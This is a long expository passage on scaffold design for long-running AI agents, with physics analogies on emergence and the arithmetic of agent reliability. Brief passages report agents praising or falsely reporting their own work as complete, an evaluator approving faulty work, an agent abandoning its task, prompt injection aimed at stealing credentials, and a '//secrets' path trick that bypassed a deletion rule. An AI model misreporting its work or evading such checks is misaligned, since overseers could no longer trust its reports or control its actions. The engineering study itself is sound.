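The next session starts with an empty context window and repeats the first step. Almost everything that makes it a continuation of the same project is on disk. If the renaming code broke something, the new session can restore an earlier version without knowing why anyone wrote the faulty one.

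The arrangement still relies heavily on the model following instructions. Keeping the feature list in JSON makes the agent less likely to delete a difficult feature, but doesn't prevent it. The agent also decides for itself whether a feature passes, and its check may be faulty, as Kimi K3's was.

### Removing parts when the model improves

Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), by the engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran, describes a successor harness with three agents. A planner expanded a short request into a full specification, a generator built the app, and an evaluator clicked through the running app and reported faults. The generator worked in "sprints" of one feature each, and before each sprint it agreed in writing with the evaluator on what would count as finished. One sprint had 27 criteria for a single screen of a game editor.

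Rajasekaran used a separate evaluator to judge the work because agents praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. The evaluator was lenient too. In early runs it found real faults and then gave reasons to approve the work anyway, so Rajasekaran read its logs and revised its prompt over several rounds.

The scaffold's first test was a request for a program to make retro video games. Claude Opus 4.5 working alone produced an app whose game characters appeared but didn't respond to the controls. The three-agent version cost more than 20 times as much and produced a playable game, although a wall too high to jump blocked Rajasekaran's progress.

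Rajasekaran then tried to simplify the scaffold. When he cut it radically, he couldn't match the original's results or tell which parts had mattered, so he began removing one part at a time. Lance Martin, also of Anthropic, describes further removals with newer models. The table combines the accounts of Anthropic and Martin (2026), in *Unhobbling agent harnesses*.

| Part | Why engineers added it | What happened to it |
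|---|---|---|
| Context resets, which replace the agent with a fresh one and a handover note | Claude Sonnet 4.5 hurried to finish as its context window filled | Dropped with Opus 4.5, which rarely did this |
| Sprints | Opus 4.5 needed them to stay coherent on long builds | Dropped with Opus 4.6 |
| Evaluation after every sprint | Agents overlooked faults in their own work | Reduced to checking the finished app with Opus 4.6 |
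| Planner | Without it, the generator built too few features | Kept with Opus 4.6 |
| A tool for "thinking" between actions | Early models could reason only in their visible output | Mostly unnecessary from Claude 4 onwards |
| Instructions to double-check work | Earlier models reported work as complete without checking | Anthropic advises removing them from Opus 5 onwards |

To test the simplified version, Rajasekaran asked for a browser-based music production program. The run took about four hours and cost $124. The generator worked coherently for more than two hours without sprints, but the evaluator still found that users couldn't drag audio clips along the timeline. In a later round, it found that the record button didn't capture sound. Rajasekaran concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost only for tasks beyond what the model does reliably alone.

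This is an engineer's judgement of a few expensive runs. The two projects don't show how much quality each part added, because the model, the scaffold and the test app all changed between them. Martin gives numbers, but from a toy benchmark of 44 customer-support tickets. Telling Claude Opus 5.5 to look up an order again after each refund or escalation raised the cost per ticket by 23%, and having a second model review every tool call raised it by 89%, but neither improved the results. A reviewer has little to catch on easy tickets, so the test can't show whether these checks help with work at the limit of the model's ability.

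Martin also reports that Claude Code's developers removed over 80% of its system prompt for Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on coding evaluations. For example, they replaced a rule against writing comments with an instruction to match the surrounding code. Older versions also had rules to prevent mistakes such as deleting files, and coding evaluations might not show the effect of removing one.

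### What developers added in the meantime

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) describes a hosted service that originally kept everything in one container, an isolated software environment. If the container failed, the service lost the session. The engineers then split the service into a log of every event, a loop that runs the model, and a sandbox where the agent's code runs. The loop writes each event to the log. If the loop crashes, the software starts a new one, which reads the log and continues from the last event. If the sandbox fails, the model receives an error message and can request a new one.

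The log also makes compaction less risky, because the original messages stay in it and the loop can fetch any stretch of them later.

In *The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite*, Dai (2026) found both tendencies in other developers' scaffolds by reading the source code and change history of DeepAgents, Pi and DeepSeek Harness. The three started from very different design philosophies. LangChain's DeepAgents came with planning, memory and helper agents built in. Its developers have since dropped its standard prompt, cut the built-in advice on using tools, and made planning an option in the settings for one model.

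Pi went the other way, starting with a prompt of about 300 tokens. Its main loop is still only 796 lines long, but the code around it now runs to 146,170 lines. That code includes an append-only session record and a stored marker of what the agent was doing, so that a run can resume after a crash. DeepSeek Harness started nearer the middle and reuses one of Pi's packages. Dai summarizes the trend as less coaching and more durability.

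Three scaffolds can't establish a general law, especially since their developers know one another's work and a single analyst read the code with AI assistance. Some of Pi's growth is also unrelated to durability. For example, one program of almost 3,000 lines catalogues the quirks of different models.

Dai also reproduced defects in these parts. In DeepAgents, a rule against deleting the folder "/secrets" failed if the agent wrote the path as "//secrets", because the rule treated the two paths as different and the file system treated them as the same. An older part of Pi could mistake a temporary limit on requests for a full context window, and then permanently replace the history with a summary. Storage and permission checks therefore need as much testing as the model, though engineers can reproduce such defects and fix them permanently. None of the three scaffolds keeps a record that an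 outsider could verify without trusting the software that wrote it.

### Does more scaffolding bring more completed tasks?

Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, studied the source code of eleven coding agents, ranging from roughly 100 lines in mini-SWE-agent to more than a million in Codex. They hypothesize that success rises steeply as the first few parts are added, such as a loop and a command line, and then levels off, with further scaffolding mainly improving safety, ease of use and room for extensions. This remains a hypothesis because they read the code and didn't run the agents against each other. For Claude Code, they had to use a copy of the source from March 2026 that was circulating online.

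mini-SWE-agent's high scores on bug repair fit the idea, while the help that larger scaffolds give on whole programs suggests that the curve levels off later for harder work. Barbaste and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues that sits awkwardly with it. An automated process improved a scaffold that began with only a command line, and the researchers then measured what each addition contributed. Long-term memory added 5.6 percentage points, tools 3.3 and code that intercepts steps of the loop 2.2, while the new system prompt lowered the score by 2.3. Storing state, in other words, helped to complete tasks as well as to make the agent dependable.

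Barbaste and colleagues compared the April and July 2026 code of eight agents that had also been in an earlier edition of their study. Some rules had moved out of the prompts. For example, Codex's newest prompts no longer include an instruction not to commit code, because a software setting now controls this. A large scaffold isn't necessarily safe. Hermes and OpenCode both have large scaffolds, but neither uses the operating system to isolate the agent from the rest of the computer.

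### Keeping intermediate results up to date

A session log records what happened, but not which conclusions still hold. *Intermediate Artifacts as First-Class Citizens* (Rosen and Rosen, 2026) proposes storing an agent's intermediate results as separate objects that people and agents can revise. In the paper's example, a system writing a policy memo on expanding telehealth first produces summaries of the evidence, a table of claims, criteria for the recommendation, and a plan. Then someone adds a requirement that the policy not increase spending in its first year.

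When the budget changes, the agent in Rosen and Rosen's design revises the criteria. The software tracks that the ranking of options and the plan depend on the criteria, so it has the agent rebuild both and then the memo. The evidence summaries stay as they were because they don't depend on the budget. An agent with only a transcript and a finished memo would probably patch the memo instead.

Each object needs seven properties. It must have a declared type, an internal structure, an address, a version, a list of what it depends on, and a status showing whether it is current or superseded. Later steps must also be able to use it directly. Ordinary memory systems often lack the status, so a search of an agent's notes might return both old and new criteria without indicating which apply.

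Anthropic's feature list has most of these properties, but it doesn't record dependencies. If the owner of the claude.ai clone decided that conversations must be encrypted, dozens of features marked as passing might need new tests, and the list wouldn't show which ones. The quick check at the start of each session would catch only the most obvious breakage.

Rosen and Rosen, of the company ThruWire, expect their design to make long-lived work easier to inspect and revise, but they don't claim it makes models smarter. The expected benefit seems plausible, though they support it with examples rather than measurements. Someone also has to maintain the dependencies, and a missing link would make an outdated plan look current.

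### Designing around feedback

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, want a theory to guide such choices. They turn to cybernetics, the study of control and communication that Norbert Wiener and others founded in the 1940s. Its basic idea is the feedback loop, in which a regulator compares the desired state $r$ with the actual state $y$ and applies a correction

$$u = K(r-y),$$

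where $K$ sets how strongly it responds. In the session above, $r$ is the feature list, $y$ is what the browser shows, and $u$ is the next edit. The loop breaks if the model receives a test result but carries on with its old plan, a failure that Wang, Yang and colleagues call feedback blindness. They credit scaffolds with preventing this by putting each result back in front of the model in a form it has to deal with.

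Ashby's law of requisite variety limits what any regulator can do. Let the variety $V$ of a system be the logarithm of the number of states it can be in. If $E$ is the environment, $R$ the regulator and $E'$ the outcome after regulation, then

$$V(E') \ge V(E)-V(R).$$

Suppose that eight kinds of fault can occur, each needing a different response, and the scaffold can only retry or stop. If variety is measured as a base-2 logarithm, the faults have a variety of 3 and the responses a variety of 1. The outcomes then have a variety of at least 2, so the eight faults lead to at least four different outcomes, but the operator wants just one. Better tools and a model that can tell the faults apart would both help.

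Wang, Yang and colleagues propose two levels of control to prevent drift. A fast inner loop repeats the original task to the model, tracks the current subgoals and triggers new planning when the agent strays. A slow outer loop changes the goal itself, or asks a person, but only after repeated failure. Separating the two is meant to keep an agent from treating a routine disturbance as a reason to change its goal, as the vending agent did when it closed its business over a late delivery.

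The proposal is a position paper, and so far it mostly gives existing practices a common vocabulary. The equation needs a measurable gap between $r$ and $y$. A browser test can measure that gap for a goal like "a user can rename a conversation", but vaguer goals have no measurable gap. Martin's results also show that more feedback isn't always better. For example, looking up the same order twice costs money and gives the model no new information.

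### Which parts would a perfect model still need?

Some parts of a coding agent compensate for the model's weaknesses, and a better model can make them redundant. A model that never made a coding mistake wouldn't need sprints, reminders to double-check or a reviewer. It would still need the project's state to be stored somewhere, because it would retain nothing between calls. It would still need limits on its permissions, because greater ability doesn't establish whether the owner has authorized a payment. A customer who didn't trust it would also still want a record of what it had done.

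Developers have removed coaching and added logs, recovery and enforced settings, which mostly follows this division. The evidence is less independent than it looks, since Pi appears in both source-code studies and much of the rest comes from Anthropic.

Developers can also make compensating parts unnecessary by training their effect into the model's weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this harness distillation. In one failed attempt, a model learned from runs in a scaffold that had extra tools, then kept trying to use those tools after they were gone. Its success rate on a chemistry task was 12% both before and after training. A progress file can't be replaced this way, because its contents change every session while the weights stay fixed.

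A part's function doesn't always show whether better models will still need it. *StateHarness* (Zhang, 2026) had a coding agent record its current problem, findings and unfinished work, and the software kept a short brief for later decisions. This raised the share of tasks completed from 29.4% to 35.3% on one set. On another, the agent fixed more bugs but also broke more tests that had previously passed. Although parts that store state should last, a model that kept better track of its long history might not need this brief, because the information was already scattered through that history.

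The benefit of keeping old text available depends on whether the task ever requires it. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Wang (2026) compared 176 combinations of settings across four models. Letting the models retrieve text that the scaffold had removed from their context did not improve accuracy, because they rarely retrieved any. By contrast, JAZ's access to its full history greatly improved its recall over a simulated academic year.

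A part of the scaffold is lasting if it provides information or control that exists nowhere else. The progress file is lasting if it holds the only account of why the last session abandoned an approach, and compensating if it repeats what the git log already makes clear. One part can also do both jobs, as a time limit on commands does. *The harness that decides least wins* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) reports a small test in which agents had to run a build that took 35 seconds. They succeeded in one of four attempts when the scaffold stopped every command after 20 seconds, and in all four when the model could choose the limit. Some limit is still necessary, as Kimi K3's frozen image editor showed, but these models chose better limits than the scaffold's fixed 20 seconds.

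Permissions can also go out of date, with worse consequences than the money wasted by an outdated reminder to double-check. A permission that was safe only because the model was weak can become a security hole once the model improves, even if nobody changes the scaffold. In the original version of its hosted service, Anthropic ran the agent's code in the same container as the passwords and access tokens, so an attacker who slipped instructions into the agent's input could try to get the agent to read those credentials. Anthropic then moved the tokens out of the sandbox's reach, and a separate program now fetches them from a vault and makes the call on the agent's behalf. The more obvious remedy, issuing tokens that allow very little, assumes that the agent can't do much harm with a limited token, and a more capable model might find a way.

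## Why a gas, a magnet and a whirlpool keep their properties

A whirlpool keeps its shape, the air in a sealed jar keeps its pressure, and a magnet keeps its poles, all without anyone maintaining them. In *Emergence*, McKenzie (2025) calls a property emergent if the whole system has it and the individual parts do not. All three properties are emergent in this sense, but they last for different reasons.

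### Gas: averaging and conserved totals

The pressure on the wall of a jar comes from molecules hitting it. At any given moment, one molecule may hit the wall hard, softly or not at all. Suppose that each of $N$ molecules contributes an amount with average $m$ and typical deviation $s$, independently of the others. The total then has an average of $Nm$ but a typical deviation of only $\sqrt{N}\,s$, because high and low contributions largely cancel. The size of the fluctuations relative to the total is

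$$\frac{\sqrt{N}\,s}{Nm} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\cdot\frac{s}{m}.$$

If $s$ is about as large as $m$, the total for 100 molecules fluctuates by about 10%. For $10^{22}$ molecules, roughly the number in a small bottle of air, it fluctuates by about $10^{-11}$, or one part in a hundred billion.

This works only if the contributions are nearly independent. If every pair had a correlation of 0.01, the fluctuations would never fall below about 10%, however many molecules there were. Each collision between gas molecules directly affects only two of them, so distant molecules move almost independently.

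Averaging can also bring a gas back to its usual state. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Ehrenfest model, in which molecules move at random between two connected chambers. At each step, one randomly chosen molecule has a fixed probability of moving to the other chamber. If 60 of 100 molecules are on the left, the next one to move has a 60% chance of coming from the left. The numbers therefore tend to even out, although no force pushes any molecule towards the emptier side.

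Averaging explains why the pressure is steady from moment to moment, but it stays the same from one day to the next because the gas's energy and number of molecules are conserved. Collisions pass energy between molecules without changing the total, and a sealed, insulated jar lets neither energy nor molecules escape. These totals and the jar's volume determine the pressure at which the gas settles, however the molecules start out. If someone lets out a tenth of the air, the gas settles at a lower pressure, and nothing inside the jar will restore the old one.

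### Magnet: forces that restore alignment

In a magnet, neighbouring atoms influence each other strongly. The Ising model, a standard simplified model of a magnet, treats each atom as an arrow that points up or down. Two neighbours have $2J$ more energy when they point in opposite directions than when they point the same way, where $J$ is the strength of the interaction. On a square grid each arrow has four neighbours, so reversing one arrow in an aligned region adds $8J$ of energy.

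A common way to simulate heat is to pick arrows at random and reverse each with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta E/T}},$$

where $\Delta E$ is the resulting change in energy and $T$ is the temperature in units of energy. At $T = 1.5J$, an arrow in an aligned region has a 0.5% chance of reversing when the simulation picks it. Once it has reversed, it has a 99.5% chance of turning back the next time, provided its neighbours haven't changed. The magnet thus corrects small disturbances by itself. Above a critical temperature of about $2.3J$, heat overcomes this effect, and the magnet as a whole no longer points either way.

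An attraction between neighbouring atoms isn't always enough to keep a magnet magnetised. In a single line of atoms, reversing a stretch creates mismatches only at its two ends. This takes $4J$ of energy whether the stretch contains ten atoms or a million, so heat breaks up the order at any temperature above absolute zero. On a square grid, the energy needed grows with the length of the boundary around the reversed region, which makes large reversals very unlikely at low temperatures. The grid therefore stays magnetic at those temperatures, even though its atoms and the forces between neighbours are the same as in the line.

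The forces in the model do not favour up over down. Anderson (1972) explained in *More Is Different* how a large system can still stay in one of two states with equal energy. An ammonia molecule is a small pyramid that turns itself inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, does so a tenth as often, and a sugar molecule with about 40 atoms never does. Some crystals have a positive and a negative end, and reversing them would not change their energy. But such a crystal is so large that neither heat nor quantum effects could reverse it in a time comparable to the age of the universe. Anderson calls this broken symmetry because the crystal points one way even though the laws of physics favour neither direction.

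The restoring forces in a magnet preserve its current direction of magnetization. A strong enough outside field can reverse that direction, and the same forces then maintain the new one.

### Why different materials behave alike

As a magnet warms towards its critical temperature $T_c$, its magnetization $M$ falls towards zero according to

$$M \propto (T_c - T)^{\beta}.$$

The exponent $\beta$ is about 0.33 in three-dimensional magnets whose atoms align most easily along one axis. The same exponent describes how the difference in density between a liquid and its vapour shrinks to zero near the temperature at which the two become indistinguishable. The Ising model fits these measurements even though a fluid has no grid or arrows. Physicists call this universality. It arises because the regions in which atoms behave alike grow far larger than an atom near the transition, so most atomic details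 no longer affect the exponent.

The exponent still depends on whether the system has two or three dimensions, and the critical temperature depends on the material. Iron loses its magnetism at about 770°C and nickel at about 355°C.

Laughlin and Pines, in *The Theory of Everything* (2000), use the word "protectorate" for a stable state of matter whose large-scale behaviour depends on a general principle and not on microscopic details. For example, every crystal carries sound because it resists changes of shape, whatever its atoms are, so physicists learn little about the atoms by measuring the sound. Laughlin and Pines also argue that nobody can, in general, derive such principles from the equations for the particles. But the philosopher Jeremy Butterfield, whom McKenzie cites, found four systems whose emergent behaviour does follow from the underlying theory, which counts against treating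 this as a general rule. Engineers can rely on the behaviour whether or not anyone can derive it.

A system's behavior can be insensitive to microscopic detail and still be easy to disturb. Universality, the similarity in behavior between different materials, is strongest near a magnet's critical temperature, but that is also where any one magnet is least stable over time. In the ideal case of an infinitely large magnet, the response to an outside field becomes infinite at the critical temperature, so even a very faint field has a large effect.

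### Whirlpool: a pattern that needs a supply

A magnet needs no outside supply to stay magnetic, but a whirlpool over a drain lasts only while water keeps arriving with some rotation and leaving through the drain. Water keeps most of its angular momentum as it moves inwards, so water that moves from 20 centimetres to 2 centimetres from the centre circles about ten times as fast. Friction constantly slows the rotation, and new water replaces the lost angular momentum.

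The whirlpool soon forms again after you pass a hand through it, because the inflow and the drain are still there. It dies away if you plug the drain, even though all the water remains in the basin. The pattern therefore depends on the flow and the boundary, not on any particular water. McKenzie makes the same point about convection, which forms regular rolls in a fluid heated from below. The rolls depend as much on the temperature difference and the distance between the hot and cold plates as on the properties of the molecules.

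A stronger supply doesn't always make the pattern more stable. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz studied three equations for a single convection roll. One of their parameters, $r$, is the temperature difference divided by the smallest difference that produces convection. Below $r = 1$ the fluid stays still, and above it steady rolls form. With Lorenz's settings for the fluid, the rolls become unstable at about $r = 24.7$ and the motion becomes chaotic: tiny differences at the start grow until two runs no longer resemble each other. McKenzie cautions that three equations can't describe a fluid realistically under such strong heating. However, real convection also becomes turbulent when the heating is strong enough.

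### When a summary predicts its own future

An engineer can work with the pressure and temperature of a gas and ignore its molecules. Rosas and colleagues give a precise condition for when a summary is enough in this way. Let $X_t$ be the full details of a system at time $t$, and let $Z_t = f(X_t)$ be a summary of them, such as the number of molecules in the left chamber. For systems whose next state depends only on the present one, the summary is a closed macroscopic description if

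$$P(Z_{t+1}=z \mid X_t = x) = P(Z_{t+1}=z \mid Z_t = f(x))$$

for every detailed state $x$ and every summary value $z$. In other words, the present details affect the next summary only through the present summary. Someone who knows every detail can't predict the next summary any better than someone who knows only the current one.

The Ehrenfest model with two molecules has four detailed states. Suppose that one molecule, picked at random, changes chambers at every step.

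| Where the molecules are | Number on the left now | Number on the left next |
|---|---|---|
| Both on the left | 2 | 1 |
| First on the left, second on the right | 1 | 0 or 2, equally likely |
| First on the right, second on the left | 1 | 0 or 2, equally likely |
| Both on the right | 0 | 1 |

The number of molecules on the left is a closed description. Only the two middle states share a number, and they have the same chances for the next number, so knowing which molecule is where doesn't help predict it.

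Recording only whether the left chamber is empty fails as a summary of the same system. "Both on the left" and "one on each side" then both count as "not empty", but the left chamber can't be empty one step after the first arrangement and has a 50% chance of being empty one step after the second. Knowing the exact arrangement therefore helps predict whether the chamber will be empty better than the summary alone does.

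You can't always tell whether a summary is closed by watching it alone. In another four-state example from Rosas and colleagues, states 1 and 3 lead to state 1 or 2 with equal probability, and states 2 and 4 lead to 3 or 4. The summary records A for states 1 and 2, and B for states 3 and 4. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the record of As and Bs looks exactly like a series of fair coin tosses, but anyone who can see the detailed state can predict the next letter every time.

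Closed descriptions are useful for control as well as prediction. Rosas and colleagues prove that, if the model includes everything that affects the system, setting the summary gives as much control over the summary's future as setting every detail. They also note that most ways of grouping detailed states are not closed. Conserved quantities are always closed, because their next value is the same as their present value.

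A closed description is sufficient for prediction, but it doesn't have to be steady. With two molecules, the number on the left keeps jumping between 0, 1 and 2. With $10^{22}$ molecules, the same kind of rule applies, but averaging over so many molecules almost always keeps the number extremely close to half the total.

### Glass, turbulence and weather

We can test a summary by preparing two samples that share it but have different histories, and seeing whether they behave alike. The physicist André Kovacs did this in the 1960s with polyvinyl acetate, a plastic that forms a glass. *The Kovacs effect* (2009) describes how he cooled a sample, waited, and then abruptly warmed it to a new temperature. He timed this so that the sample's pressure, volume and temperature matched those of a sample that had fully settled at that temperature.

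The sample that Kovacs had just warmed expanded, reached a maximum volume and then shrank back, whereas a settled sample would have kept its volume. According to *Memory formation in matter* (2018), the time of the maximum depends on how long the sample spent at the lower temperature. Pressure, volume and temperature are therefore not enough to predict how a glass will change, although they are enough for a simple gas that has settled. *Memory effects in glasses* (2020) concludes that a full description needs further "hidden variables".

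Yet a glass window pane can keep its shape for centuries, so a property can be very stable even when the usual summary doesn't predict how the material will respond to a change. Anderson regarded glasses as an open problem and thought they might behave in more complex ways than crystals.

In turbulence, by contrast, eddies constantly form and break up, though they are still emergent because no molecule is an eddy. *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether the random motion of molecules could affect large eddies. Averaging makes this noise so weak that engineers normally leave it out of their equations. The researchers added this noise to a simplified model of turbulence that represents each size of eddy with a single variable.

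The noise first made the smallest eddies unpredictable, and the disturbance then spread to larger and larger ones. With values typical of the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere, the model's formula predicts that eddies a metre across become unpredictable after about 10 seconds, and eddies a kilometre across after about 17 minutes. In ordinary chaos, each tenfold reduction in the initial error delays the failure of a forecast by about the same amount of time. In this model, the time hardly depended on the strength of the noise, so a more precise starting measurement would extend the forecast very little.

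Different kinds of noise still led to the same probabilities for the speed of the eddies, even though no individual flow was predictable. Bandak and colleagues did not simulate the full equations of fluid motion, because no computer can solve them for such strong turbulence, and it is not yet known whether real fluids behave this way.

In weather, too, averages are easier to predict than single events. A forecaster can confidently predict that July in London will be warmer than January, but not whether it will rain there on a particular afternoon three weeks from now.

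## Where the comparison between physical order and language model agents fails

A gas, a magnet and a whirlpool each stay the same for a known physical reason. A language model agent can keep its goal in the same way only if something in the agent keeps the goal stable.

### Who draws the comparison

Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* that agents, tools and people can together have abilities that none of them has alone. They measure this by "functional agency", which requires a system to act towards an objective, represent how its actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. A thermostat acts on the temperature but has no model of outcomes and can't adapt, so it doesn't qualify. An agent that runs experiments and sees its predictions fail might gradually learn what causes what. Agents that share how confident they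 are might learn when to be less confident.

These are proposals about ability, drawn more from psychology, neuroscience and biology than from physics. None implies that an agent's goal will last. Miehling and colleagues also write that the new abilities are not "automatic" and that people must design the conditions for them.

The whirlpool comparison comes from Strix's *What Happens When You Leave an AI Alone?*, a December 2025 post on Tim Kellogg's blog. Strix is an agent running on Claude that helps Kellogg track his tasks. Its scaffold starts it every two hours, even when nobody has written to it, and supplies stored text about its identity. According to the post, this text may sustain the agent's varied behaviour the way flowing water sustains a whirlpool.

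### Simple parts and complex surroundings

Krakauer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of emergence. In "knowledge-out" emergence, many simple, nearly identical parts follow simple rules and produce complicated structure through their interactions, as in magnets and gases. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system such as a brain, an economy or a language model absorbs structured information from complicated surroundings, and its parts change individually in the process. The iron atoms in a magnet are all alike, whereas training adjusts each of a language model's weights separately to fit human-written text.

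A physicist who has studied one piece of pure iron knows a lot about the next piece, but a property of one language model may be missing from its successor because the successor was trained differently. For instance, the talk of cosmic unity in conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 gave way to other topics in later versions.

Knowledge-in systems can still be stable. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of an error-correcting memory made of simple neuron-like units. But they see no obvious "free" structure in such systems, so a claim of emergence has to identify both the large-scale property and the small-scale mechanism behind it. For an agent that keeps its goal, the mechanism could be any of those that stabilize physical systems.

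### Averaging

The pressure of a gas is a sum of many nearly independent contributions, so it becomes steadier as molecules are added. An agent's chance of finishing a long task is more like a product of its chances at each step, because each step builds on the last and one bad step can ruin the job. Failure therefore becomes more likely as the number of steps grows, and an agent with 99% accuracy per step gets through 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time.

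Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same arithmetic to work out how long a task an agent can complete. If each step succeeds with probability $p$ and the agent never corrects an error, the number of steps it can complete with probability $s$ is

$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

If every step must be correct, an agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. Small gains in accuracy can thus make much longer tasks possible, but only because errors become rarer, not because they cancel out as random fluctuations do in a gas.

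An operator could try to restore averaging by running several copies of an agent and taking the majority answer, but this works well only if the copies fail independently. Data from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, suggest that they often don't. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert, and a model's 50% time horizon is the length at which it should succeed half the time. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Majority voting can't help with tasks that every copy fails. Sinha and colleagues also found that voting only marginally increased the length of the tasks their models could execute.

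### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

A radioactive atom might be a better comparison than a gas. It doesn't wear out, so its chance of decaying in the next minute is the same however long it has already lasted. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail in much the same way, with a constant risk for each minute that a human would need for the task. If $T$ is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then

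$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T}.$$

Under Ord's formula, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The formula fitted METR's early data roughly as well as METR's own curve. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

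Hamilton (2026) tested this by allowing the risk to change with the length of the task. In terms of the 50% horizon, Hamilton's curve is

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T)^{\kappa}}.$$

With $\kappa = 1$ the risk is constant, and with $\kappa$ below 1 it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated $\kappa$ to be below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord then withdrew the constant rate and gave about 0.6 as a typical $\kappa$ for agents in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). The table applies the formula to agents and humans with the same 50% horizon.

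| Length of task | Constant risk ($\kappa = 1$) | Typical agent ($\kappa = 0.6$) | Human ($\kappa = 0.37$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A falling risk of failure may be a sign that agents recover by themselves. People have a lower $\kappa$ than agents, and Hamilton suggests this may be because they correct their errors better. More capable models failed less often overall, but Hamilton found no link between a model's size and its $\kappa$. Larger models therefore didn't seem to come closer to the human pattern, though the estimates for individual models are uncertain.

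The curves can't show recovery directly, however, because they are based on passes and failures on separate tasks of different lengths, not on a record of when each run went wrong. If half of all tasks had a half-life of one hour and the other half had one of ten hours, almost all the successes on ten-hour tasks would come from the easier half. The risk would then appear to fall with length even if it was constant within every task. Ord warned of this effect in 2025, and GPT-5's mixture of tasks it always passes and tasks it always fails is consistent with it.

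Later data also don't fit a constant risk. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. A constant risk would put its 80% horizon at nearly four hours, but METR's curve put it at a little over one. This is partly because models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a few such failures can change the estimate for long tasks. When METR treated every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon almost doubled.

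Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The rate of progress is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tried different ways of handling the human times. The doubling time of the horizon always changed by less than 10%, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

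*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's newest update, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. METR's staff judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful. A failing test alerts a coding agent to an error it needs to recover from, whereas a badly designed evaluation may give no sign that anything is wrong.

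### Restoring forces

In a magnet, neighbouring atoms turn a stray atom back into line. A simple calculation shows how much a similar tendency would help an agent. Let $x_t$ be the chance that the agent is on task at step $t$. At each step, an agent on task drifts away with probability $d$, and an agent off task returns with probability $r$, so

$$x_{t+1} = (1-d)\,x_t + r\,(1-x_t).$$

If $r$ is zero, $x_t$ shrinks towards zero. Otherwise it settles at $r/(r+d)$. The table uses 1% drift per step and an agent that starts on task.

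| Step | On task, with no recovery | On task, with 9% recovery per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 93% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 90% |

Even a modest tendency to return to the task makes a large difference, and it matters more the longer the run. With only 1% recovery, the agent would eventually be on task half the time.

But 90% is an average over time. The agent with 9% recovery still has a 63% chance of drifting at least once in the first 100 steps, and each lapse lasts 11 steps on average. A lapse that long may be harmless if the agent is writing a report, but an agent could also delete a customer database in 11 steps. The calculation also assumes that the probabilities stay fixed, but experiments suggest that an agent's earlier mistakes can change them.

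### Errors that breed errors

Sinha and colleagues gave models a task so simple that planning and knowledge hardly mattered. The input contained a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But without written reasoning, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

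Accuracy also fell from turn to turn. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which a chosen share of the answers were wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100, counting an answer as correct if the model had updated the previous total properly, even if that total was wrong.

With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the input caused some of the decline. Length alone barely reduced the accuracy of models with more than 200 billion parameters. But all these models made more errors when the history contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and increasing model size didn't fix it. They suggest that a model trained to produce plausible continuations will follow a history full of mistakes with more mistakes.

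A model that copies its own history tends to return to what it was doing before, which is useful only if it was doing the right thing. A magnet has the same weakness, since its restoring forces hold it in the wrong direction once something has reversed it. The trading agents that kept buying the wrong stocks after taking over a drifted run seem to have been stable in this unhelpful way.

Reasoning models did much better on the running total. Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to think before answering were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may train a model to succeed at the task instead of producing a likely continuation. Their other explanation is that the software removes earlier reasoning from the input, so the model starts each turn afresh.

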